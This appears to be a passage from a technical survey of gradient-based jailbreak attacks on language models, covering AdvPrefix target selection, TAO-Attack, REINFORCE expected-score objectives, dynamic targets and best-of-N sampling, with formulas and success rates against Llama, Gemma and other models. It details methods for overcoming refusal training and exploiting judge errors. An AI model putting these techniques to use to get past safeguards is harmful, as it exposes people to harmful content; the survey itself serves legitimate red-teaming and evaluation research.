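On Gemma-2, unfaithful answers fell from 67.8% to 35.0%, but direct refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.0%. This reflects the conflict between the two criteria. The standard opening was easy to elicit from Gemma-2 but often led to unfaithful answers, while the replacements were harder to elicit but led to faithful answers more often. On Llama-3.1, refusals fell from 48.3% to 18.0% but unfaithful answers rose from 18.1% to 33.0%, so some of the attacks that got past a refusal ended in an answer to a different question.

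The effect of the longer text is perhaps the best evidence that the objective itself improved, since better optimisation should bring the tester closer to the outcome if the objective is good. On the three newer models, the longer text had barely helped with the standard opening, but with one selected opening it added 15 points on Llama-3 and about 9 on each of the other two.

The case for using several openings is weaker. Several openings clearly beat a single one on Llama-3.1, by 15 points with the short text. In the other six comparisons, the two differed by at most about two and a half points, sometimes in favour of the single opening, and differences that small mean little with 50 requests.

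The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives a larger gain on Llama-3, from 14% to 80%. This result is for the model that improved most, in the more permissive setting where GCG wrote the entire prompt. In that setting, one selected opening raised success from 14.1% to 79.5% on Llama-3, from 42.1% to 72.6% on Llama-2 and from 7.4% to 51.2% on Gemma-2. Llama-3.1 rose only from 47.0% to 58.9%, and about 39% of its responses were unfaithful with either target.

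The selected openings improved AutoDAN as well as GCG. AutoDAN writes readable prompts one token at a time, and Zhu and colleagues found that the selected openings raised its success rate on Llama-3 from 5.2% to 77.9%. On the other three models, the rate rose by between 9 and 16 points.

The same judge picked the openings and scored the results, so the selection could have favoured openings that this particular judge scores highly. As a check, the whole-prompt attacks were also scored with three other judges, and results improved on all four models under each of them. On Llama-3, the HarmBench judge's figure rose from 27.8% to 82.2%. The smallest gain under any of the three was 5.6 points, on Llama-3.1. The improvement is therefore real, though its size depends on the judge.

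A separate judge compared the content of the attacked model's responses with that of an uncensored model's. It preferred the attacked model's response about 10% of the time with the standard opening and 30% to 50% of the time with selected openings. A rate of 50% would mean that the two models' responses were equally harmful. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety training had not generalised to openings it hadn't covered.

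### Loosening the loss instead of choosing the opening

A tester can also keep a preset opening and change what the loss demands of it. Yang and colleagues did this by stating the desired opening in the prompt and scoring only its first tokens. If $x'$ is the request with the opening stated and $m$ is smaller than the target's length $T$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guided}}(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y^{\star}_t \mid x' \oplus s,\; y^{\star}_{<t}),$$

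where $x' \oplus s$ stands for the two texts together, in whichever order. AdvPrefix looks for a target close to what the model would say anyway. Here the prompt moves what the model would say closer to the target.

The number of scored tokens matters more on some models than on others. In a series of runs on Llama-3, success fell from 85.2% to 71.8% as the loss was extended from two tokens to the full target. (The second figure is well above the 51.0% for a fully scored target in the main experiment, but results in that experiment varied widely between runs.) On Llama-2, the same prompts worked 21% of the time when the loss had covered two tokens and 2.5% when it had covered the full target. On Qwen2, a model with weaker safeguards, they worked about 87% of the time either way. A model that complies easily apparently does so even when the prompt is overfitted to another model's wording.

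Scoring so few tokens carries the same risk as targeting only the first word. The instruction in the prompt seems to guard against this, but the loss doesn't measure whether the model goes on to answer the request. The method relies on an opening that extends to the label of the first step, which takes the model further into an answer than "Sure, here is" does.

Its practical advantage is that it needs neither a list of candidates nor sampled completions for choosing among them. Yang and colleagues searched for a single text using 20 requests from HarmBench and reused it unchanged on other sets. On 320 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, the text raised success on Llama-3 from 37.9% to 74.4%. On 217 harmful questions collected from real attacks and online platforms, success rose from 29.2% to 75.1%.

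### Penalising what follows the opening

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other fault. It also keeps a preset opening, but adds a second term to the loss that depends on what the model writes after that opening. This term changes during the search.

In the first stage, the loss rewards the opening and penalises a refusal after it:

$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) = -\log p(y^{\star} \mid x \oplus s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x \oplus s \oplus y^{\star}).$$

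The refusal $r$ is one the model gave to the same request with random text attached, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search penalizes one such refusal at a time, moving to the next when the loss stops improving.

Once the model's response begins with the target, the second stage takes over. The tester can't reward the right continuation, because nobody has written it down. The loss therefore penalises the wrong one, meaning whatever the model has just produced after the opening, which I will call $c$ in the formula:

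$$\mathcal{L}_2(s) = -\log p(y^{\star} \mid x \oplus s) + \beta \log p(c \mid x \oplus s \oplus y^{\star}).$$

If the model writes the opening and then something harmless, the search tries to make that continuation less likely so that a harmful one might replace it. If the model refuses for several steps in a row, the search returns to the first stage.

Both stages try to raise $P(H \mid A)$ during the search, whereas AdvPrefix measures it once beforehand. However, each penalty applies to only one specific text. A model can refuse in many ways, so making one wording less likely may make another more likely. The second stage does update the penalized text as the model's responses change. Fixed targets have a similar drawback, since they reward only one wording of a compliant response.

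Xu and colleagues compared TAO-Attack mainly with I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG that uses a target response stating that the output is harmful. When both methods started from the same simple text, TAO-Attack raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 68% to 92% and cut the average number of steps from 604 to 305. On Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

Not all of this comes from the loss, because TAO-Attack also has a new rule for choosing which tokens to swap. In an experiment that separated the parts, ordinary GCG with the I-GCG target succeeded on 55% of requests, and the new swapping rule raised this to 65%. Adding the first-stage loss raised it to 100%, but the same step removed the I-GCG target, so the 35-point gain can't be divided between the penalty and the less awkward opening.

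The second stage had no room to improve the success rate. It reduced the average number of steps from 261 to 243, about 7%, but each step takes 7.1 seconds, compared with 6.1 in the first stage, so it may save almost no time. This experiment provides little support for the second stage, though the idea makes good sense and a harder set of requests might show a benefit.

The three repairs cannot be ranked by their reported success rates. Xu and colleagues report that plain GCG succeeds on 54% of AdvBench requests on Llama-2, while Zhu and colleagues report 13.0% for the same attack on the same model. The two studies used different selections of requests, starting points and definitions of success. Yang and colleagues used HarmBench requests and its more lenient judge. Each result compares a repair with its own baseline and provides little evidence of how it would do against the other two.

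### The price of choosing beforehand

AdvPrefix requires computation before the search that fixed openings avoid. Measuring follow-through takes 25 sampled completions for each candidate. If a request has 100 candidates, for example, the model must generate 2,500 responses and the judge must evaluate them. For a set of 50 requests, that becomes 125,000 responses. Zhu and colleagues list this added computation as a limitation. The tester selects openings only once for each model and request and can reuse them in later attacks, but must repeat the selection for a new version of the model.

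Twenty-five completions also give only a rough estimate. An opening with a true follow-through of 0.5 could easily score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. When the tester picks the highest-scoring openings from many candidates, some will have scored well by luck, and their follow-through in the actual attack will be lower than measured.

The judge's mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary evaluation because they affect the choice of target as well as the final count of successes. If a judge tends to accept long numbered lists that contain nothing useful, selection will favour openings that lead to such lists, and the search will then optimise for those openings. The judge that Zhu and colleagues built agreed with human labels on about 94% of responses from Llama-3.1 but only 86% from Gemma-2.

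The remaining limitation is that the list is fixed before the search begins. Both measurements describe the model's behaviour under prompts that the search will soon replace. An opening with a starting loss of 40 may be left off the list, even if it would have become the easiest route to an answer after 300 steps. A listed opening may stop leading to an answer as the appended text changes, and the loss would not reflect this. Aiming at several openings lets the search switch among the listed ones, but the loss does not reward an intermediate prompt that makes the model begin a good answer in some other way.

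## Optimising an expected score instead of a target string

In February 2025, two months after AdvPrefix appeared, Geisler and colleagues proposed an objective based on a judge's score instead of a target string. The attack searches for the prompt that would give the model's responses the highest average score.

### The expected score as a probability

Write $R(y)$ for the score between 0 and 1 that the judge gives a response $y$. The expected score of an appended text $s$ weights each response's score by the probability of that response:

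$$J(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x \oplus s)\, R(y).$$

Suppose a model trained to refuse limericks refuses a prompt 70% of the time (score 0), writes a clumsy verse 20% of the time (score 0.5) and writes a proper limerick 10% of the time (score 0.9). The expected score is 0 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. A change to the prompt that turns refusals into limericks raises the expected score, whatever word the limericks start with.

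If the judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, $J(s)$ is the total probability of the responses it accepts. This is the sum in the ideal objective, with the judge's verdicts standing in for the set $Y_x$. Scores in between need a further assumption, which is that the judge is calibrated. Of all the responses that a calibrated judge scores at 0.3, exactly 30% really do carry out the request. The score is then the probability of success given the response, $R(y) = P(H \mid y)$, and so

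$$J(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x \oplus s)\, P(H \mid y) = P(H \mid x \oplus s).$$

With a calibrated judge, maximising the expected score therefore means maximising the probability of a harmful response.

Geisler and colleagues assume calibration but don't test it. Their judge is the HarmBench classifier, a language model that outputs "yes" or "no", and they compute the score from the probability of "yes" and the probability of the most likely other answer. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In practice, almost every score was close to 0 or 1. In effect, the search therefore maximises the probability that this particular judge outputs "yes".

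The formula also works for other kinds of misbehaviour. For example, with a judge that scores factual errors, the same search would look for prompts that make a model say false things.

### A gradient from sampled responses

GCG can easily compute the gradient it needs for a target string, because the text is known. The expected score, like the ideal objective, is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. Sampling a few responses and averaging their scores gives an estimate of $J$ but no gradient, because the sampled text is fixed and its score doesn't change when the prompt changes slightly. Changing the prompt only changes the probability that the model writes that response.

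REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992, builds a gradient from this fact. Write $p(y)$ for $p(y \mid x \oplus s)$ and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the appended tokens. Geisler and colleagues show the judge only the original request and the response, so $R(y)$ doesn't depend on $s$, and

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} R(y)\, \nabla p(y).$$

This is still a sum over all responses, and it isn't an average that sampling could estimate, because $p(y)$ no longer appears as a weight. The rule for differentiating a logarithm brings it back. Since $\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla p(y) / p(y)$, we can replace $\nabla p(y)$ with $p(y)\, \nabla \log p(y)$:

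$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} p(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y)\big].$$

The tester can sample several responses, multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's score, and average the results. GCG already computes the same kind of gradient for its target string.

A small example shows that this estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose a model writes a limerick (score 1) with probability 0.2 and otherwise refuses (score 0), and the prompt affects only the log-odds of a limerick. The expected score is 0.2, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The slope of the log-probability is 0.8 for the limerick and −0.2 for the refusal, so a sampled limerick contributes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 to the estimate and a sampled refusal contributes 0 × (−0.2) = 0. The average contribution is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the true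 slope, but each sample gives either 0 or 0.8.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every score reduces this noise. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log p(y)\big] = b \sum_{y} \nabla p(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With a baseline of 0.2 in the example, a limerick contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a refusal contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, so the search now also uses information from refusals. The average is still 0.16, but the variance falls from about 0.10 to 0.06.

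A natural baseline is the average score of the sampled responses. However, if a response's own score is part of its baseline, the baseline depends on that response and the proof above no longer applies. The leave-one-out baseline averages only the other responses' scores, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. With $K$ sampled responses, the weight of response $i$ is

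$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j).$$

Geisler and colleagues took this version from language-model training, where Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that it consistently beat PPO, a more complicated standard algorithm. The attack adjusts the prompt and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers.

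With four responses that score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the weights are:

| Score | Average of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The loss that the search minimises is a weighted sum of ordinary target-string losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log p(y_i \mid x \oplus s).$$

A positive weight moves the search towards prompts that make the response more likely, and a negative weight moves it away from them. Here the search is pulled strongly towards the first response and pushed away from the other three, including the one that the judge scored at 0.1. In a batch with scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, that same response would have a weight of 0.1, and the search would move towards it. The search can therefore favour a half-hearted answer early on and move away from it later, when other responses in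 the batch score higher.

If all four responses get the same score, every weight is zero and the search gets no signal. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues compute the baseline as if there were an extra response that scored 0.1. This changes the weights in the table to 0.85, −0.15, −0.275 and −0.275. Four refusals now get −0.025 each, so the search moves away from all of them. Four responses that score 0.9 get 0.2 each.

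Pushing away from one refusal may only make a differently worded refusal more likely, as in TAO-Attack. Resampling the responses at every step helps, because the new refusal soon appears in the sample and is then avoided too.

### Seed responses and the bias they bring back

The usual fixed-target loss is a special case of this objective. If the sampler always returns the same preset opening, regardless of what the model outputs, and the judge always scores it 1, there is only one response and no baseline, so the loss reduces to $-\log p(y^{\star} \mid x \oplus s)$.

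Sampling responses from the model's actual distribution creates the opposite problem. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in a thousand times, a batch of four samples will include one only 0.4% of the time. Nearly every batch would consist of refusals, which can steer the search away from refusing but don't provide a harmful response to steer it toward.

For this reason, Geisler and colleagues mostly choose the responses instead of sampling them. Each step uses up to four responses. One is a seed response, usually the standard affirmative opening, which the model extends if it is too short. The others are a random sample, the greedy response and, if the search has already produced one, a harmful response from the model. They also give the seed's original text a minimum score of 0.5, even if the judge scores it lower.

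This makes the estimate biased again. In an unbiased estimate, each response counts in proportion to how often the model produces it, but here the seed counts at every step, even if its probability is $10^{-14}$. Importance sampling, a standard correction, would multiply each weight by the ratio of the model's probability for the response to the sampler's. For such an unlikely seed, that ratio would be almost zero, and the search would again have no direction. Geisler and colleagues mention the correction but leave it out because the biased version worked well.

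The search therefore starts out much like a fixed-target attack. With a seed that scores 0.5 and two refusals that score 0, the weights are 0.47, −0.20 and −0.20. If the model later gives three harmful responses that score 0.9 while the seed stays at 0.5, each of those responses gets a weight of 0.3 and the seed gets −0.2. The search then moves away from the opening it started with.

Geisler and colleagues saw something similar when they followed an attack on Llama 3 8B step by step. The random response first became harmful at step 7, and the greedy response at step 17. The seed became more likely over the first steps, then less likely again after step 17. The attack succeeded without the seed becoming very likely.

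### Results on HarmBench

Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on the 200 standard HarmBench requests with two search algorithms. One was GCG. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats each token it may change as a mixture of all possible tokens, adjusts the mixtures along the gradient and then rounds them to real tokens. They left the other settings of both algorithms essentially unchanged. The success rates are for the greedy response:

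| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected score | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The rate rose in all ten comparisons, and with GCG it more than doubled on Llama 3 8B. Some of the successful responses looked nothing like the standard opening, and a few models refused in their first sentences and then answered.

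The weakest result is for PGD on Llama 2, where the gain of five points amounts to ten requests. With only one run per request, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The objective alone can't explain the small gain, since GCG gained 24 points with it on the same model. Perhaps PGD rarely found a prompt that made Llama 2 produce anything harmful, which would have left the search with little to use except the seed and refusals. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that attacks on Llama 2 mostly end in direct refusals.

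On Llama 3 8B, a well-chosen fixed target improved the attack nearly as much as optimising the expected score. Geisler and colleagues found that openings selected by AdvPrefix raised ordinary GCG's success rate from 35% to 70%, compared with 73% for the expected score seeded with the standard opening. Seeding the expected score with AdvPrefix openings gave 81%. Selecting these openings took about five minutes per request. The expected score had a much larger advantage on a version of the model with an added defence.

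### Which responses helped

To find out which of the four responses mattered, Geisler and colleagues added them one at a time to a GCG attack on Llama 3 8B. The judge scored the greedy response at two lengths:

| Responses used | Success at 128 tokens | Success at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only (ordinary GCG) | 29% | 35% |
| Plus one random response | 22% | 36% |
| Plus a longer seed | 24% | 34% |
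| Plus an earlier harmful response | 42% | 56% |
| Plus the greedy response | 66% | 73% |

Adding a random response did not help, although the derivation calls for random responses. The rarity problem probably explains this. Early in an attack, the random response is nearly always a refusal, so it adds one more text to avoid and a lot of noise. Geisler and colleagues also tried drawing more random responses and found little benefit for the extra computation.

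The large improvements came when the search began to use a harmful response that the model had already given, and again when it included the greedy response. The first result supports adaptive targets, since the model's own answer guided the search much better than the preset opening alone. The second is harder to interpret because the evaluation also uses the greedy response. Adding it to the loss brings the search closer to what the evaluation measures, but may not bring it closer to the expected score.

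Other parts of the method also favour the greedy response. When comparing candidate prompts, Geisler and colleagues leave out the random response because a single random sample is too unstable. Once the greedy response is harmful, they accept only new prompts that keep it harmful. They say they avoided choices that would help only under greedy evaluation. In the attack they followed step by step, random responses also became more harmful after the greedy one did. But their success rates are based on one response per prompt, so they don't show how much the average score over all responses rose.

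### Choosing among candidates

GCG uses its objective twice at each step, first to shortlist token swaps and then to choose among the candidates. To separate these two uses on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues proposed swaps in three ways (at random, with the fixed-target gradient, or with the new gradient) and chose among the candidates with either the fixed-target loss or the new loss.

The new objective helped most in choosing among candidates. Random swaps were the worst way to generate them, but still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the new objective was used for selection. Candidates generated with the old fixed-target gradient were also good enough when selected this way. Geisler and colleagues suspect that GCG generates so many varied candidates at each step that a good one is usually among them, even when the gradient is computed for the wrong text.

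This makes the long derivation of the gradient less important than it looks. An attack without gradients could still rank candidates by the weighted loss if it can get the probabilities of whole responses.

Later work on a different objective also suggests that candidate selection is a bottleneck. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, kept a short preset target and changed only the rule for choosing candidates. The new rule supplements the current loss by giving extra weight to the first few tokens and using the gradient to estimate how much further improvement each candidate allows at the next step. A further correction penalises candidates that this rule scores too highly. In a search for one text that works on many HarmBench requests, success on Llama 3 8B was 20.5% for GCG, 61.5% for the guided method of Yang and colleagues and 96.0% for the new rule. Without the estimate of future improvement, the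 new rule's success rate was 80.5%.

Xiao used neither a judge nor sampled responses during the search, so better selection is possible without an expected score. Some of the gain that Geisler and colleagues found may therefore come from fixing a weakness of GCG that has little to do with the choice of target.

### Cost and noise

Geisler and colleagues generate responses only for the current prompt and judge them once, because doing this for every candidate would take far too much compute. They then compute how likely each candidate makes those same responses. Within a single step, the method therefore still scores candidates against fixed target strings. If a candidate would lead the model to a new and better answer, its score doesn't reflect this until the search adopts the candidate and samples again.

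For Llama 3 8B on one high-end GPU, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds. A step with the new objective took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Most of the extra time in the slow case went to comparing candidates, which took 8.9 seconds because it requires computing the probabilities of long responses. Generating the responses took 3.4 seconds and judging them took 0.6. To save time, the search compares candidates on shorter stretches of the responses until the judge finds something harmful in them.

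Averaged over one experiment, a PGD step took 33 times as much computation as before, compared with about 9 times for a GCG step. The increase is larger for PGD because it produces only one new prompt per step, so it can't spread the computation for the responses over many candidates.

To compare the attacks at equal running times, Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number, on Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3, their attacks were still ahead at most running times, so the improvement doesn't come only from more computation.

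Noise also makes the loss hard to interpret. The responses and their baselines change from step to step, so a loss of 2 at step 50 may not be comparable to a loss of 3 at step 60. The true expected score is a consistent objective, but Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate, which uses a few hand-picked responses, is not strictly consistent. They still found that it tracked progress well. To choose the best prompt at the end of an attack, they use a modified loss that heavily penalises prompts whose greedy response is harmless.

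### What the judge adds and distorts

The judge's mistakes can distort this search, as they can distort the selection of openings in AdvPrefix, and the judge's ordinary error rate doesn't show by how much. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 5% of a random sample of harmless responses, always because they are long numbered lists. Once the search has found a prompt that makes the model write such harmless lists, the judge is wrong every time.

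The PGD experiments partly test this. Because memory was limited, Geisler and colleagues used a smaller HarmBench judge during the search and the main one for the final evaluation. When the search optimised for the smaller judge, that judge accepted 96% of Gemma 1.1 2B's responses at 128 tokens, and the main judge accepted 70%. With the fixed target, which doesn't optimise for either judge, the figures were 66% and 58%. The new objective thus widened the gap between the judges from 8 points to 26. It also widened the gap on Gemma 1.1 7B and Llama 3 8B.

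Some of the apparent success was therefore specific to the smaller judge, but exploitation of that judge does not explain the whole gap. When the main judge was given longer versions of the responses, the measured success rate for Gemma 1.1 2B rose to 82%, which suggests that some answers had not reached the relevant content after 128 tokens. GCG used the main judge for both the search and the evaluation, so its results do not provide a similar check for exploitation.

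Geisler and colleagues found no systematic errors in a random selection of successful attacks, but at least one of the successes they printed is doubtful. In that example, Gemma 1.1 2B was asked how to use a file-sharing site without getting caught, and it generated advice to avoid copyrighted and illegal content.

The near-binary scores also make it hard to measure the search's progress, because a response that is almost good enough gets about the same score as a refusal. Geisler and colleagues partly work around this by scoring the first part of a response as well as the whole. If two responses begin with the same words and only one later becomes a refusal, the shared words get the higher of the two scores, so the later refusal doesn't lower the score of a promising opening.

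A tester can also use a judge without REINFORCE. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the model's current response, represented as adjustable numbers for each token. It changes these numbers to raise a safety classifier's estimate that the response is unsafe, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. It then adjusts the prompt to move the model's output towards the altered response, and repeats both steps.

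This gives the search a direction even when every response so far is a refusal, which is when REINFORCE struggles. But the proof that the two steps together solve the original problem treats prompts and responses as continuous. Real prompts consist of discrete tokens, and rounding to them may lose some of the search's progress. The method also targets one response at a time and ignores the distribution of the model's other responses. Huang and colleagues report 96% success on Llama 3 after 100 steps, compared with 43% for the best earlier white-box attack they tested with the same number of steps.

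### Several weighted targets or the single best one

Geisler and colleagues weight a handful of responses of very different quality. A simpler approach is to sample many responses, pick the best and use it as an ordinary target for a few steps before sampling again. *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) picks the response that a judge scores as most harmful. Its successor, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, also scores responses for relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. Both use only the opening of the chosen response as the target, so the search never has to reproduce a long text exactly.

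Xiu and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the four best responses and weights them by the leave-one-out rule, again with an imaginary extra response that scores 0.1. They then rescale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. If the four scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 0.35, 0.225, 0.1 and −0.025 before rescaling, and about 0.50, 0.32, 0.14 and −0.04 after. The default method would give the first response a weight of 1 and ignore the rest.

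Although the formula is nearly the same as in REINFORCE, these weights no longer estimate the gradient of the expected score. That estimate requires responses to appear as often as the model would produce them. Here the sampling setting favours unusual responses, and only the four highest-scoring ones are kept. This normally removes refusals, which mostly determine the search direction in Geisler and colleagues' method. The search instead moves slightly away from the worst of the four, which is still a fairly good answer.

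Weighting several targets clearly helps when the judge is unreliable. If the top-scoring response is nonsense, the single-target method optimises towards it until it samples again, whereas the weighted method also moves towards the second and third. The weighted method can also make progress when the best response is hard to reach but another is easy.

However, the weighted loss adds the logarithms of the responses' probabilities, whereas AdvPrefix adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The weighted loss also gives equal credit for equal relative improvements, regardless of the starting probability. If two equally good responses have the same weight and probabilities of 0.30 and 0.001, doubling either probability lowers the loss by the same amount, although the first change adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a good response and the second adds only 0.1. Sampling responses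 in proportion to their probabilities would correct for this, because the first response would appear 300 times as often as the second.

With negative weights, the loss can also keep falling as an unwanted response becomes less likely, even if no good response becomes more likely. Xiu and colleagues limit this problem by capping how much any one response can contribute to the loss. If no response has a positive weight, they fall back on the single best target.

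Choosing one target avoids these complications and takes less compute, since the model has to score only one text for each candidate prompt. Xiu and colleagues used a single target by default and in their headline results, so those results are little evidence about whether weighting would do better. A single target makes most sense when the tester samples often and has a good judge. Otherwise, spreading the weight over several responses is probably safer.

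## Drawing more responses instead of improving the target

An adaptive attack usually draws more responses from the model than a fixed-target attack, and each response is another chance to succeed. Some of the gains credited to better targets might therefore come from asking more often. A model that samples its responses may refuse a request most of the time but occasionally comply, so a tester who repeats even a weak prompt often enough may get a harmful answer.

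Drawing more responses doesn't explain the main results for AdvPrefix or the expected-score objective (REINFORCE). *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) compares how attacks count success. It lists the AdvPrefix rate as an average over 25 responses and the REINFORCE rate as the result of a single response, so neither method got credit for its best response out of many. Extra responses are a more plausible explanation for the success of attacks that check responses throughout the search and stop at the first success. Attacks that refresh their target by sampling can easily do this.

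### The arithmetic of asking again

If each response to a prompt misbehaves with probability $p$, and the draws are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one in } n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Drawing more responses raises the chance of getting a harmful one without improving the prompt. If each response has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 18% after 10 draws, about 50% after 35, and about 87% ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) after 100.

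Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried this without any attack. They sent Llama 2 7B 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording. With one response per request, nothing succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests produced at least one success according to the judge that checks how specific and convincing an answer is. Their own informal reading put the figure at 42%. (A check for refusal phrases put it at 100%, but that check also accepts gibberish.)

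Tests with one response per prompt miss most of this. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that they misclassify 7.6% of prompts, and recommends drawing at least three responses. That helps with models that often switch between refusing and complying with the same prompt, but if a model fails in only 2% of its responses, three draws would include a failure only about 6% of the time.

### When the arithmetic fails

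A model running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed gives nearly the same response every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment where this setup made the hundred draws for each request effectively one attempt repeated. The fault was hard to spot because every stored response was genuine. To detect it, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of draws. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments.

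Temperature zero doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) repeated prompts 100 times and found that about 5.5% of responses failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. These averages don't show whether many prompts fail occasionally or a few fail nearly always, and the formula gives very different results in the two cases.

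Draws from the same prompt can also share its difficulty. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates the number of variations of a prompt from the number of responses to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all variations succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 2%, so one response to each of 100 variations gives the familiar 87% chance of at least one success. But 100 responses to a single variation give only a 49% chance, because half the time the tester has picked a variation that never works.

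Requests differ in the same way. If a tenth of them succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average is again 2%, but 100 draws succeed on only 10% of requests. Using the average rate in the formula therefore overstates how much repeated draws help.

Estimating a separate rate for each request causes the opposite error. A request that failed 100 times out of 100 gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts failure no matter how many draws follow. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Predictions from separate estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average. Fitting a distribution of rates across all requests reduced the error to 1.7 points.

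Under their fitted distribution, the share of requests for which all $N$ attempts fail shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, making a hundred times as many attempts would cut that share to a tenth. The decline is much slower than the formula for a single shared rate predicts, because the remaining requests are the hard ones. Biroli disputes the exact law and finds that the exponent drifts as attempts increase, so forecasts far beyond the tested range are less certain than a straight line on a plot suggests.

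Extra attempts can even change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt's letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five attacks that take several turns of conversation. Some lost much of their advantage once all five had the same budget, and repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate ways of inventing new strategies. Still, how an attack wrote its prompts accounted for most of the variation in success.

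### A budget for prompts and responses

Since both searching and sampling cost compute, the useful comparison is between attacks that spend the same amount. Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as $T$ search steps, with $n_t$ responses drawn from the prompt at step $t$. If a step costs $C_{\text{opt}}$ and a response costs $C_{\text{resp}}$, the tester looks for the most harmful response obtainable within a budget $B$:

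$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( C_{\text{opt}} + n_t\, C_{\text{resp}} \right) \le B.$$

Ordinary GCG draws a single response after its search, and at the usual settings that response takes less than 0.01% of the total compute. A GCG step takes about 92 times as much compute as a 256-token response, and a step with the REINFORCE objective takes about 392 times as much. Running two fewer GCG steps would therefore free enough compute for more than 180 responses.

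Beyer and colleagues tried three schedules for sampling responses. Suppose a search has ten steps and the tester can draw 50 responses in total. Optimise-then-sample draws all 50 from the final prompt. Uniform sampling draws five at every step, which gives more variety but uses some responses on early, less optimised prompts. Block sampling is a compromise that might draw ten from each of the last five prompts.

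The experiment ran five attacks on four models with the first 100 HarmBench requests, and generated over five billion tokens. The attacks were GCG, its REINFORCE version, BEAST, PAIR and AutoDAN. BEAST also searches for text to append but needs less compute, and PAIR has a second model rewrite the prompt. This AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks and is different from the attack of the same name that Zhu and colleagues tested. Beyer and colleagues saved the prompt from every step and sampled responses to each one at temperature 0.7, so they could compare schedules afterwards without rerunning the attacks.

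All three schedules did much better than a single greedy response and differed little from each other. At equal compute, adding responses raised the success rate by up to 37 points. (The first version of the paper, *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, gave 48 points in July 2025.) The most efficient mix matched the ordinary attack with far fewer search steps and 100 to 200 responses, and in the best cases needed about a hundredth of the compute. That saving is in arithmetic operations, and a tester would have to generate responses in parallel to save a similar amount of time.

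The next table shows the success rate with one response and with 50. It matches the number of responses, not the compute:

| Model | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% → 73% | 37% → 84% | 61% → 96% | 9% → 27% | 18% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 65% | 37% → 68% | 71% → 96% | 21% → 52% | 12% → 36% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% → 12% | 4% → 13% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 3% | 1% → 5% |
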